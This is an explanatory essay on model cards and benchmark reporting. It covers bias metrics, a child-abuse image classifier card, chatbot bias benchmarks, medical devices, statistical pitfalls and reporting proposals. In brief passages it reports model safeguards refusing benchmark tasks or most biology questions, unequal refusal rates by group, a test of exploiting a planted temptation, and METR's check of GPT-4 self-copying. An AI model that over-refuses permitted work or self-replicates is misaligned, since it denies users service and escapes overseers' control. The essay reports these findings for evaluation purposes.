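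The card for Jigsaw's toxicity classifier compares versions 1 and 5 of the model. Version 1 had trouble with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". After the team worked on the problem, version 5 performed much more evenly across identity terms. Users had found the fault in version 1, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that a card at launch might have exposed it sooner. The comparison also shows how quickly a card goes out of date, because anyone relying on the version 1 results would have been badly wrong about version 5.

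Jigsaw's researchers created synthetic test comments by writing template sentences and swapping identity terms in and out, because real comments that mention certain groups are disproportionately abusive. This isolates the effect of each term, but the test covers only a small set of very specific sentences.

Jigsaw's own researchers later criticized pinned AUC, the metric on this card. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't depend on a threshold. To calculate pinned AUC for a term, a tester takes the comments containing the term, adds an equally large sample from the whole test set, and computes AUC on the mixture (*Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, 2022).

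An invented example shows the purpose of the mixing. Suppose harmless comments score 0.1 and toxic ones 0.5, except that comments with the word "gay" score 0.6 when harmless and 0.9 when toxic. The classifier ranks every toxic comment with that word above every harmless one with it, so its AUC on those comments is 1. But a website that sets its threshold low enough to catch the other toxic comments will also delete every harmless comment containing "gay". If half the comments with the word and half of those without it are toxic, and the word is rare overall, the pinned AUC is 0.75, which reveals this problem.

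*Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) showed that pinned AUC becomes unreliable when the share of toxic comments differs between groups. In the invented example, if nine in ten of the comments with the word "gay" are toxic and all the scores stay the same, the pinned AUC rises to 0.94. That makes the classifier look nearly fine, although the website would still delete every harmless comment with the word. Pinned AUC can also exaggerate a bias. The sample card avoided this problem because its synthetic test set had the same mix of toxic and harmless comments for every term, but a developer who applied the metric to real comments could be badly misled.

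*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes three separate scores instead. The first is the ordinary AUC on comments that mention the group. The second compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't, and the third compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless ones that don't. In the invented example, the scores would be 1, 0 and 1 whatever the mix of comments. The second score would be 0 because of the specific fault in the example, which is that harmless comments with the word rank above insults without it.

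### OpenAI's classifier for images of child abuse

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. ROOST, which builds free safety software for online platforms, calls it the first model card for any such classifier (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of abuse images that investigators have verified. That method cannot recognize images nobody has seen before, so the new classifier is meant to detect them. OpenAI provides it free to organizations that apply and can review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. The classifier is meant to flag images for a trained person to judge. NCMEC also helped OpenAI train and test it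 on access-controlled material from past cases.

OpenAI reported the results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) highlights the results by race. The classifier's main signal correctly flagged about 61.3% of the positive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. Its false negative rate for images tagged as Black was therefore about 38.7%, two and a half to four times the rates of 9.7% to 15.5% for the other groups. A small sample is unlikely to explain the gap, because even if the 61.3% were based on only 100 images, its 95% confidence interval would end near 71%.

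The gap is harder to interpret outside the test. Rodriguez and colleagues infer that abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected, but only "if the test set is true to life". OpenAI depended on data from other organizations, whose past cases may not resemble what people upload to a given platform. The tags are someone's estimates of race, using US categories that don't measure physical appearance. ROOST adds that OpenAI acknowledged weaker results for some age groups and named kinds of material it had not yet tested.

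OpenAI also explains in the card that the share of correct flags can be very different on real traffic because the base rate is different. In an invented example, a classifier finds 90% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. On a test set that is half abuse images, 99.9% of its flags would be correct. On a platform where one upload in 100,000 is an abuse image, ten million uploads would produce about 90 correct flags and 10,000 false ones. An organization therefore needs reviewers in place before it switches such a tool on.

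The reception was warm, and much of it came from people with a stake in the result. OpenAI connected the classifier to ROOST's review software at launch, and ROOST's founding president, Camille François, co-wrote the five-author article by Rodriguez and colleagues. So did Margaret Mitchell, who led the original model card paper. In April 2026 both had also co-written *Why AI 'Model Cards' Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), which called for detection and error rates by skin tone, gender, age and region. OpenAI has now supplied most of these, with race in place of skin tone. Rodriguez and colleagues still expect OpenAI to investigate the disparity and demonstrate improvement.

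François and colleagues predicted that no company would want to be the first to publish imperfect results. Other developers of such classifiers still publish no cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether 61.3% is better or worse than the rest of the market. Rodriguez and colleagues think similar biases probably exist elsewhere. Some evidence supports this, but it does not show that the biases always run in the same direction. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers that filter sexual images of any kind. They found that the classifiers wrongly flagged women more often than men and tended to make mistakes on lighter-skinned and younger people.

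### Chatbots

A confusion matrix needs a yes-or-no answer, a known truth, and a person or thing that belongs to a group. A conversation with a chatbot may have none of these. If somebody asks for a wedding toast, there is no correct toast to compare the answer with, and the model usually has no information about who is asking.

The older method of counting errors by group still works for some language tasks. Mitchell and colleagues suggested comparing a speech recognition system's word errors across groups of speakers. A company that builds a tool on a chatbot to accept or reject job applicants can also count the tool's errors by group, because each answer is yes or no. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model has no single task like this on which to count errors.

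Developers have mostly turned to bias benchmarks, which test how a model writes or reasons about groups of people. One of the best known is BBQ, by Parrish and colleagues, a large set of multiple-choice questions. In one of them, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a ride by phone, and the model must say which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The passage doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is that one can't tell, and a model that picks the grandfather has relied on a stereotype. Other versions of the passage do contain the answer, which catches models that always choose "can't tell". In another benchmark, BOLD, testers give the model the opening words of sentences about people from various groups and score its continuations on measures such as negativity and toxicity.

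These benchmarks differ from Gender Shades, which measured how well a product worked on people from each group. BBQ, for example, measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes about those groups. A model could get every BBQ question right and still give worse medical advice to someone who writes in a regional dialect, and its BBQ score would not show this.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue in *Position* that the results also depend too much on how the tester sets up the test. The researchers, at the advertising company Criteo, had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about men and women who were Christian or Muslim. They varied the occupation, the wording, the random settings and the kind of text. Averaged over all kinds of text, the differences between the four groups were small, at most six percentage points. They then counted stereotyped keywords in each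 kind of text separately and compared the results with a 5% limit of the sort an auditor might use. The model exceeded the limit for all four groups when it continued a story, but for none of them when it wrote a memo for a personnel department.

An auditor would therefore have flagged the model using only stories and passed it using only memos. This is good evidence that the choice of prompts can decide the result of an audit, at least for one small model and a keyword count. It is weaker evidence about unequal treatment, because a model that exceeds the limit for every group has a general problem with stereotypes but may still treat the groups alike.

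Vladimirova and colleagues collect other signs of instability. With two image generators, SDXL and DALL·E 3, changing "a person" to "one person" in the prompt altered the mix of people shown. Khorramrouz and Levy found that the safeguards of language models refuse requests at different rates depending on which group the request concerns. Many testers discard refusals as missing data, so a model that declined most questions about one religion could look unbiased even though it gave little help to people asking about that religion.

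Recent model documents provide little information about performance across groups of people. According to Vladimirova and colleagues, the Mixtral report includes results on BBQ and BOLD, the GPT-5 report mentions a BBQ evaluation, and the DeepSeek 3 report has little or no explicit discussion of bias. The results that are reported include too little detail about the tests for readers to compare models.

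The proposed remedy is a Fairness Card, a short document that describes the evaluation rather than the model. The tester would list the kinds of prompt and the paraphrases, the random settings, the number of answers the model gave to each prompt, and the uncertainty in the results. The tester would define a refusal, state whether refusals count, and give the refusal rate for each group. The tester would name the groups and intersections covered, with a minimum number of cases for each, and explain how it changed a person's identity in a prompt while keeping everything else the same. It would identify the people or programs that scored the answers and state whether it tested the bare model or the finished product with its safeguards.

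A Fairness Card would make it much harder to present results from favorable prompts as a general finding. In the Qwen example, a reader would see "personnel memos only" and know to ask about stories. The card alone would not make two models comparable, because two companies could each fully describe a different test. The companies would also have to run the same test, and Vladimirova and colleagues want common standards as well. They say they would change their minds if large studies showed that verdicts stay the same across reasonable prompts and scoring methods, and that refusals don't fall unequally on different groups.

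### Labeling people, and protecting them

This kind of evaluation requires sorting people into groups. Buolamwini and Gebru chose skin type over race because racial categories vary between countries and over time, and people within one category can look very different. The Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin type, has its own bias, since three of its six types cover people whom others would see as white, leaving three for most of the world. For sex, Buolamwini and Gebru used the companies' male and female labels and assigned them based on names, titles such as Mr and Ms, and appearance. They acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people. None of the companies had explained whether its product was supposed to detect sex or gender identity.

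Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking people how they identify, or stating clearly that the labels record how others perceived them. The better choice depends on the harm in question. Perceived labels may suit a camera, which responds to how a face looks, but a bank that wants to know whether it turns down more applicants from a minority should ask the applicants. Self-reported labels are not possible for OpenAI's classifier, because nobody can ask the children how they identify.

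Wrong group labels usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups of equal size have true detection rates of 92% and 62%, and annotators put one person in five in the wrong group at random. The measured rates would be 86% and 68%, so the 30-point gap would appear to be 18 points. A small gap on a model card is therefore poor evidence of equal treatment if the group labels are unreliable.

Collecting the labels also creates a privacy problem, because race and health are among the most sensitive facts about a person. But a company without this data can't test for performance gaps. The portraits behind Gender Shades came from public government websites, yet Buolamwini's organization, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), has stopped distributing them. AJL's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* attributes this to European data protection law, which now covers many of the images. AJL released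 the classifiers' original outputs instead, so other researchers can check the calculations but can't run a new classifier on the same faces.

Detailed results can expose people even when the data stay private. If a hospital's card reports results for a group of three people, colleagues may be able to identify them. Mitchell and colleagues point to differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures to hide whether any particular person was in the data. The noise distorts results most for the smallest groups, whose results are already the least certain, so protecting privacy makes intersectional reporting less reliable. François and colleagues propose a different arrangement for abuse images that would also suit medical records. A trusted body such as NCMEC would keep the test set on a closed server, developers would submit their models, and the server would return only the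 error rates for each group.

### Medical devices

The public documents for AI medical devices give little information about the people the devices were tested on, although the FDA has long required drug developers to report trial results by group. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the public documents for 692 devices that the agency had authorized by 2023. Only 3.6% of them gave the race or ethnicity of the people in the tests, and 81.6% didn't give their ages. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin et al., 2025) reviewed nearly the same devices and found no demographic information in 95.5% of the summaries.

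These audits checked whether a summary described who took part, a much weaker test than whether it gave separate results for each group. Wu and colleagues came closer to the stronger test in *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), finding that only 17 of 130 devices had summaries reporting that the evaluation had considered performance in demographic subgroups. All three teams worked from public summaries. Manufacturers may have given the FDA more information in confidence, but a doctor choosing a device has only the public summary.

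Differences in performance between groups can go unnoticed even in a widely used device, such as the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared its readings with laboratory measurements of the same patients' blood. When the clip showed a reassuring 92% to 96%, the true level was dangerously low, under 88%, in 11.7% of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. These figures are close to a false omission rate, the share of reassuring answers that are wrong. A nurse needs this rate when deciding whether to give oxygen. Hospitals had relied on pulse oximeters for decades before the study. The FDA's 2013 guidance had asked manufacturers to include people with dark skin in their tests, but two such people could be enough.

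In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. It recommends testing performance in subgroups and includes a sample model card for manufacturers. Such a card would accompany evidence that a regulator has examined before the device goes on sale, unlike a card for a face classifier or a chatbot.

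## Benchmark results and what is needed to interpret them

Reporting error rates by group suits a model that does one job. Most of the figures in a current card for a general-purpose model come from benchmarks, and readers use them mainly to compare models from different companies. The comparison is fair only if the companies ran the benchmark in much the same way.

A reported result is a score together with the conditions under which a tester obtained it: the versions of the benchmark, the model and its safeguards, the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the amount of computation, and the grader. It also includes the score's uncertainty, any overlap between the benchmark and the training data, and how well people do on the same tasks.

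Omitting one test condition can reverse the ranking of two models. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. In the scores that R&D World (2026) collected from Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 reached 88.0% as a single agent and 93.3% as a team of agents. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, reached 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team. A buyer who saw Opus's team score beside Mythos's single-agent score, with neither labeled, would wrongly rank Opus higher.

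### The test and the model

Benchmarks come in versions, and a model's score can differ greatly between them. Terminal-Bench, for example, tests models on command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1, according to R&D World. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, lists Fable 5 at only 44.5% on version 4.0. The newer tasks are presumably much harder, since Fable 5 had not become worse. Anyone who left out the version number could make almost any rival look better or worse than Fable 5.

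A report of benchmark results should identify the model just as precisely, including its safeguards. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, nearly four points higher than Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's card, attributes the difference to Fable's safeguards, which triggered a refusal in 20.9% of its trials, with Opus 4.8 taking over partway through.

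Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an independent test of the next version, shows how much the score depends on how such handovers are counted. The score was 85.02% when two other Claude models took over whenever Fable 5.1 refused, and 79.03% when Vals AI counted every task that needed a stand-in as a failure. The higher figure is right for a customer who has the stand-ins switched on, and the lower one is closer to what Fable 5.1 did by itself. Readers can't tell which of these a card is reporting unless it also states the counting rule.

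A model's training data may also have included the test material. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. OpenAI was concerned that exposure to old flaws had affected such results, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws from June to August 2026 in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this test. The drop doesn't measure the effect of earlier exposure alone, because the newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI warns that some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Still, a reader who saw only the 100% score would badly overestimate Astra's success against recent flaws.

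Finally, a score needs a human baseline, because without one readers cannot tell whether 60% is poor or better than most professionals would score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch applies to its employees. Ranking first among models is therefore weak evidence that a model can take over a particular job.

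### Prompts, tools and graders

On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a paragraph of instructions, including to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI published the instructions and said it had not tuned them for the benchmark, but it mentions them only for Astra. On the main set of tasks, Astra scored 53.3%, Claude Opus 5 53.4% and Claude Fable 5 53.5%. The scores are close enough that a slightly better prompt for any of the three models could change the order.

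Readers also need to know whether a model used tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Vellum, a software company. OpenAI lists 57.2% for Astra with tools. If a card omitted "with tools", a reader might assume that Astra scored lower because it had none. A hospital that blocks web access should also look at the score without tools, even if the headline score was achieved with them.

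Some test questions have a single right answer that a program can check, but long answers need a judge, often another AI model. For HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to medical questions, OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 to grade every model and adjusted the scores for length. Astra scored 63.4% and Fable 5 scored 60.9%. A grader that slightly favored the style of related models could produce a gap of that size. There is no evidence here that GPT-5.4 did so, but knowing which model graded the answers lets a reader ask for a second grader.

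### Elicitation and repeated attempts

How hard a tester should try to get the best performance out of a model depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know whether its model could help attackers has to push it as hard as a determined attacker would, since a weaker attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. A customer wants to know how the model performs in ordinary use, at a price they can afford.

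Weak elicitation can be accidental. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, scored 5.5% on the test with recent Chrome flaws. OpenAI found that the benchmark had been cutting Sol off after 300 turns, and Sol scored 11.5% in runs at similar settings that hit fewer limits. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a reader who did not know about the limit would have found the low score reassuring.

OpenAI's figures are the maximum at any computing effort setting, so they may overstate the performance a buyer gets at a lower setting. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* is more helpful because it gives the effort setting and the rule on stand-ins beside the model's name. It also reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, at $26.54 and 44 minutes per task. More effort does not always improve results. Two days after publishing its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic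 corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on a benchmark called Vending-Bench from "max effort" to "high effort".

Repeated attempts can change a score more than any of this. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves each problem 30% of the time has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five times in a row, and so an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who ran it five times on every problem could use the same answers to report a score of 30% (the average), 83% (the share of problems solved at least once) or 16% (the share solved in at least three of the five attempts).

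The formula assumes that the model has the same chance of solving every problem. A model that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others still scores 30% with five attempts. Real models fall between these two cases, as OpenAI's results show on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. With an equal chance on every task it would have reached 96%, so there must be many tasks that Sol almost never solves. Astra went from 88.0% to 99.2%.

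The share of tasks a model solves at least once in several attempts is the right figure when success is easy to recognize. An attacker, for example, can quickly find out whether an attack works and discard the failures. For medical advice, the share solved in a single attempt is far less misleading, because a patient who gets five different diagnoses can't tell which one to believe.

### Sampling error

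Suppose two models each answer 200 questions, and one gets 164 right (82%) and the other 172 (86%). The standard error of each score, √(p(1 − p)/n), is 2.7 percentage points for the lower-scoring model and 2.5 for the other. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.7² + 2.5²), or about 3.7 points. The four-point gap is little more than one standard error, and two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Each model would have to answer about 640 questions before a four-point gap was statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

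The samples are usually not independent, because both models answer the same questions. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, but comparing the models question by question cancels out this shared effect. Only the questions on which the models score differently give evidence about which is better.

Suppose the two models get the same result on 188 of the 200 questions, and the higher-scoring one is right on 10 of the other 12. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be right on any of those 12, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 4% of the time. If they instead disagree on 40 questions and split them 24 to 16, the chance is about 27%. The scores are 82% and 86% in both cases, so a reader who has only the scores can't tell how strong the evidence is. A developer should therefore publish the results for each question,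 or at least an interval for the difference.

The same noise inflates the score when someone reports the best of several runs. If a model's true score were 84% at all five effort settings and its results varied independently, the highest of the five on a 200-question test would be about three points too high on average. That alone would account for most of the gap between the two models above.

Some testers do publish intervals. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports a leaderboard that rates models on building interactive 3D scenes, using the Elo system from chess. Fable 5.2 had 1,271 points, with a 95% interval from 1,246 to 1,297, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had 1,204, with an interval from 1,176 to 1,232. The intervals don't overlap, so the lead is probably real. By the standard Elo formula, Fable would win about 60% of their contests. However, the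 leaderboard did not show when Fable was evaluated.

### One benchmark in two documents

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. OpenAI reported results on it at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic reported results in the card for Fable 5.1, which came out two days before OpenAI's card for Astra. OpenAI's headline figure is 72.6%, while Vellum's summary of Anthropic's card highlights 41.7%. Readers can safely attribute almost none of that gap to differences between the models.

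| Condition | OpenAI on GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | OSWorld 2.0 | OSWorld 2.0 |
| Tasks | August 8, 2026 version, only tasks that work without the internet | Modified task files |
| Grading | Partial credit | Modified grading, with 41.7% in strict mode |
| Product tested | Research environment or API, which may differ slightly from ChatGPT | Safeguards on, with zero for a task if they intervened |
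| Claude Opus 5 on the same test | 70.2% | Five points behind Fable 5.1 |

The two versions of the benchmark share a name and a general kind of task, but they differ in the specific tasks, the grading and the treatment of safeguards. Strict mode presumably gives no credit for a half-finished task, which would by itself explain much of the difference in scores. A developer can have good reasons to alter a benchmark, such as repairing broken tasks, and both companies disclosed the mismatch. OpenAI specified that its Claude scores did not use Anthropic's modified tasks and grading. According to Vellum, Anthropic showed no competitor's score because the figures were not comparable with earlier ones.

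A lead on one set of tasks and one grading scale does not carry over to another. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by five points in Anthropic's test, but adding five points to Opus 5's 70.2% in OpenAI's table does not show that Fable 5.1 would get 75% and beat Astra. The fairest comparison is between Astra's 72.6% and Opus 5's 70.2%, which the benchmark's creators measured. That 2.4-point gap is small enough that a reader would want its margin of error before choosing a model because of it.

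### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, became saturated within 14 months. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

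The rise shows enormous progress in mathematics, and the revision of the problems can explain only a small part of it. But the benchmark can't measure the next step, because even a much better model could score at most 2.4 points higher than Astra. The sample also seems small. Scores of 97.6% for Astra, 87.8% for Fable 5.1 and 73.2% for Opus 5 match 40, 36 and 30 right answers out of 41, so Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 may be only four problems.

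A single new model can saturate a benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 tests how efficiently a model learns the rules of games it has never played. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, in a run that cost about $25,100, and that Opus 5 scored 30.2%. Astra then scored 99.9%, and was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and changed two settings by doing so. OpenAI says the change was not aimed at ARC-AGI-3, but Astra's score reflects the harness as well as the model.

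When scores approach the maximum, the usual response is to adopt a harder benchmark. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software, rose from 60% to nearly 100%, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). In R&D World's table, Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 6.9 points on that benchmark (95.5% to 88.6%) and by 11.1 points on the harder SWE-bench Pro (80.3% to 69.2%). The harder test separates the models better, but after a switch, readers can't follow progress from one year's card to the next unless a developer runs old models on the new test.

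### Selective reporting

A developer can mislead readers by publishing only its favorable results, even if every number is accurate. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks, each will lead on about ten by chance. If each developer then publishes only the benchmarks on which its own model leads, each developer's table will show its own model ahead on every benchmark.

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI), found that developers also report selectively by subject. Almost all the leading developers report results on common capability benchmarks, but most entries are empty for responsible-AI benchmarks, which cover safety, fairness and factual accuracy. The survey covers seven models and nine benchmarks of each kind, so each table has 63 possible entries. Developers had filled in 36 for capability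 and 5 for responsible AI. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, a security benchmark from 2024.

Stanford HAI cautions that the empty entries don't mean that companies skip safety testing. Companies run internal evaluations and hire people to attack their models, but rarely publish results on a shared set of tests. Standardizing some tests is difficult, since a fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may make no sense for a diagnostic one. Refusal of harmful requests is easier to test the same way across models, but developers still vary widely in what they report about it.

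The seven models in that survey are about a year old, but newer results follow the same pattern. OpenAI published six alignment results for GPT-6 Astra. Four have "internal" in their names, and the other two are variants of a hacking benchmark. Only one of the six includes another company's models, while the FrontierMath row has scores for three Claude models. An outsider can therefore compare Astra with its rivals far more easily on mathematics than on honesty. OpenAI also published rows in which Claude models win, so a wish to hide defeats doesn't fully explain the difference.

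Safety results also need their conditions stated, perhaps more than capability results do. Astra scored 0.0% on a test of whether it would exploit a planted temptation, against 48.2% for Sol. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added an explanation of which tests it had built after training and how the planted temptation related to the training. It also wrote that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A model that never fails in 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate of about 3%.

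An empty entry can also have an innocent cause that the reader can't see. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three biology and chemistry benchmarks and explained in a footnote that the models had refused most of the questions. Without the footnote, readers could take the blanks for an attempt to hide a strong rival or a failure to test it.

### Three proposals for better reporting

Researchers have proposed three ways to fix these problems, and their names are easy to confuse. An EvalCard summarizes one model's test results. An Audit Card describes who did the testing and the terms on which they worked. Evaluation Cards are a website that gathers results from many sources and marks what is missing.

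*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short form based on a review of 68 papers on evaluation reporting. The developer lists the kinds of input and output and the languages it tested, then gives the metric and score for every capability or safety benchmark. Results from prompts without worked examples are reported separately from those using other prompting methods. The form also has room for outside risk assessments and footnotes.

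To try the form out, Dhar and colleagues filled it in for three models from whatever their developers had published:

- For OLMo 2, an open model, they often had to look up the metrics in other papers. The developers had reported safety as one average over six datasets, so nobody could see whether the model was weak on, say, toxicity.
- For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, the release blog mentioned training in 119 languages but did not make clear which ones the company had tested. They found no safety results.
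- For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they found 13 benchmark scores but couldn't establish the metric or the prompting method for any of them. Google's blog described a safety review without giving its findings.

Three models are too few to show how common these gaps are, but in this exercise even patient specialists could not recover the conditions. The form would partly fix this, because a developer would have to write down a metric or leave a visible blank. But it has no dedicated fields for computing effort, safeguards or margins of error, so a company could complete every box and still publish the 72.6% and the 41.7% on OSWorld without an explanation.

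Dhar and colleagues want the form to be easy to fill in and not to require expensive new tests from developers. They suggest templates, completed examples, and software that drafts the entries for a person to check. They have not yet measured how long the form takes to fill in or whether readers understand it better than an ordinary card.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) observes that a technically sound test can still mislead if readers don't know who ran it and under what constraints. An Audit Card covers six subjects: who the auditors were, what they tested, how they tested it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. For each, the auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of the findings. They can include this information in an existing system card instead of a separate document.

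Twenty evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 scored an average of 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 2. Of the six subjects scored, the reports did best on what the auditors had tested, at 1.25, and worst on the integrity of the process, at 0.15. Only 7 of the 20 specified the auditors' access or resources, such as computing power and time. Only 3 gave details of how the developer had selected the auditors or of conflicts of interest, and those details mostly concerned people hired to provide a human baseline. None stated what would make its findings obsolete, such as further training of the model. The scores measure how much the reports disclosed, so a low score does not mean that the auditors did poor work.

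Readers need the missing facts to judge how well auditors elicited a model's capabilities. Auditors who had three days with a model and couldn't switch off its safeguards may miss dangerous capabilities that a patient attacker would find. Recording these facts takes auditors' time, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the burden would be heaviest for small organizations and urgent evaluations. But an auditor can record the hours worked and the kind of access in a few lines, and a reader would learn more from those lines than from another page of scores.

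*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most attention to the work that reporting requires. It argues that asking evaluators to fill in new forms duplicates work, and that such forms have historically not caught on. Its system therefore collects existing records automatically, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and accepts incomplete entries. It traces each score through up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the metric, so a reader can see that a score of 0.994 on "MATH" came from one set of 500 problems.

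The website then flags four things about a result: whether anyone could rerun the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it is comparable with other scores. It lists the missing settings by name for researchers and describes the problems in plain sentences for other readers, for example that nobody has documented how the tester prompted the model. The system gives no grades. STREAM is a separate reporting standard for chemical and biological danger tests.

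Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, usually the maximum output length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. Where a developer and an outsider had both tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records included 16.6% of these settings on average, and the developers' records included none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. The system could compare scores from different organizations in 181 cases, and in about half of these the scores differed by more than its 5% threshold.

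These numbers probably overstate how much developers conceal. The system draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteer contributions, so it may miss a setting that a company gives only in a footnote to a long PDF. The threshold also ignores sampling error, so some of the disagreements will be noise. But a setting that specialists' software can't find is of little use to an ordinary buyer, and the threshold doesn't affect the finding that almost no scores have a second source.

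Automatic collection saves developers work, but it can't recover a setting that nobody published. The system leaves developers only one field to fill in, which says whether a model or benchmark is still in use, and that field was always empty. Some of the missing facts would take almost no effort to supply, because the software that runs a test already has the temperature and the output limit in its configuration and could export them with the score. Others, such as margins of error, require repeated runs, which are expensive when a single task takes 44 minutes and costs $26.54.

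## How the largest developers have adopted model cards

Google published its first model cards for commercial products in November 2019, ten months after the Atlanta conference. They covered two features of its image-analysis service, face detection and object detection. The 2018 format suited these features because each did a single job. A card for a face detector can state that the detector finds faces without identifying anyone, and that it does worse when a face is small, turned away or badly lit.

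Cards matter even more for models that developers give away, because people who download them have no supplier to ask. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, uses each model's card as the front page of its entry. OpenAI's 2021 card for CLIP, a downloadable model that matches pictures with captions, followed the original format closely. OpenAI ruled out every deployed use, commercial or not. It also reported CLIP's accuracy at labeling faces as male or female in each of seven racial groups, which ranged from 96.5% for faces tagged as White to 98.4% for faces tagged as Middle Eastern.

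OpenAI moved to the longer system card with DALL·E 2, an image generator, in 2022 and with GPT-4 in 2023. For GPT-4, it recruited more than 50 outside specialists to red-team the model, or attack it to find its faults. The nonprofit now called METR tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and found that it could not. In the same release, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size or training data, citing competition and safety.

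Anthropic published a model card for Claude 2 in July 2023 and later adopted the name "system card". Google put the cards for its early Gemini models at the back of long technical reports. It began publishing short, separate cards with Gemini 2.5, and now also issues safety reports, such as the one for Gemini 4 Argon.

By late 2025 the largest developers' model documentation had so little in common that a reader familiar with one company's document would still have had to search for the same facts in another's. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared recent documents from five developers. Google wrote in detail about Gemini 3's training data, architecture and environmental impact as well as its safety. xAI concentrated on what Grok 4.1 refuses to do and how well it resists attack. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 emphasized the environmental footprint and further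 training. OpenAI reported the most extensive safety tests, for GPT-5, including attacks on the model by several outside organizations. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 was the most finely divided and included an assessment of the model's welfare.

### What grew and what shrank

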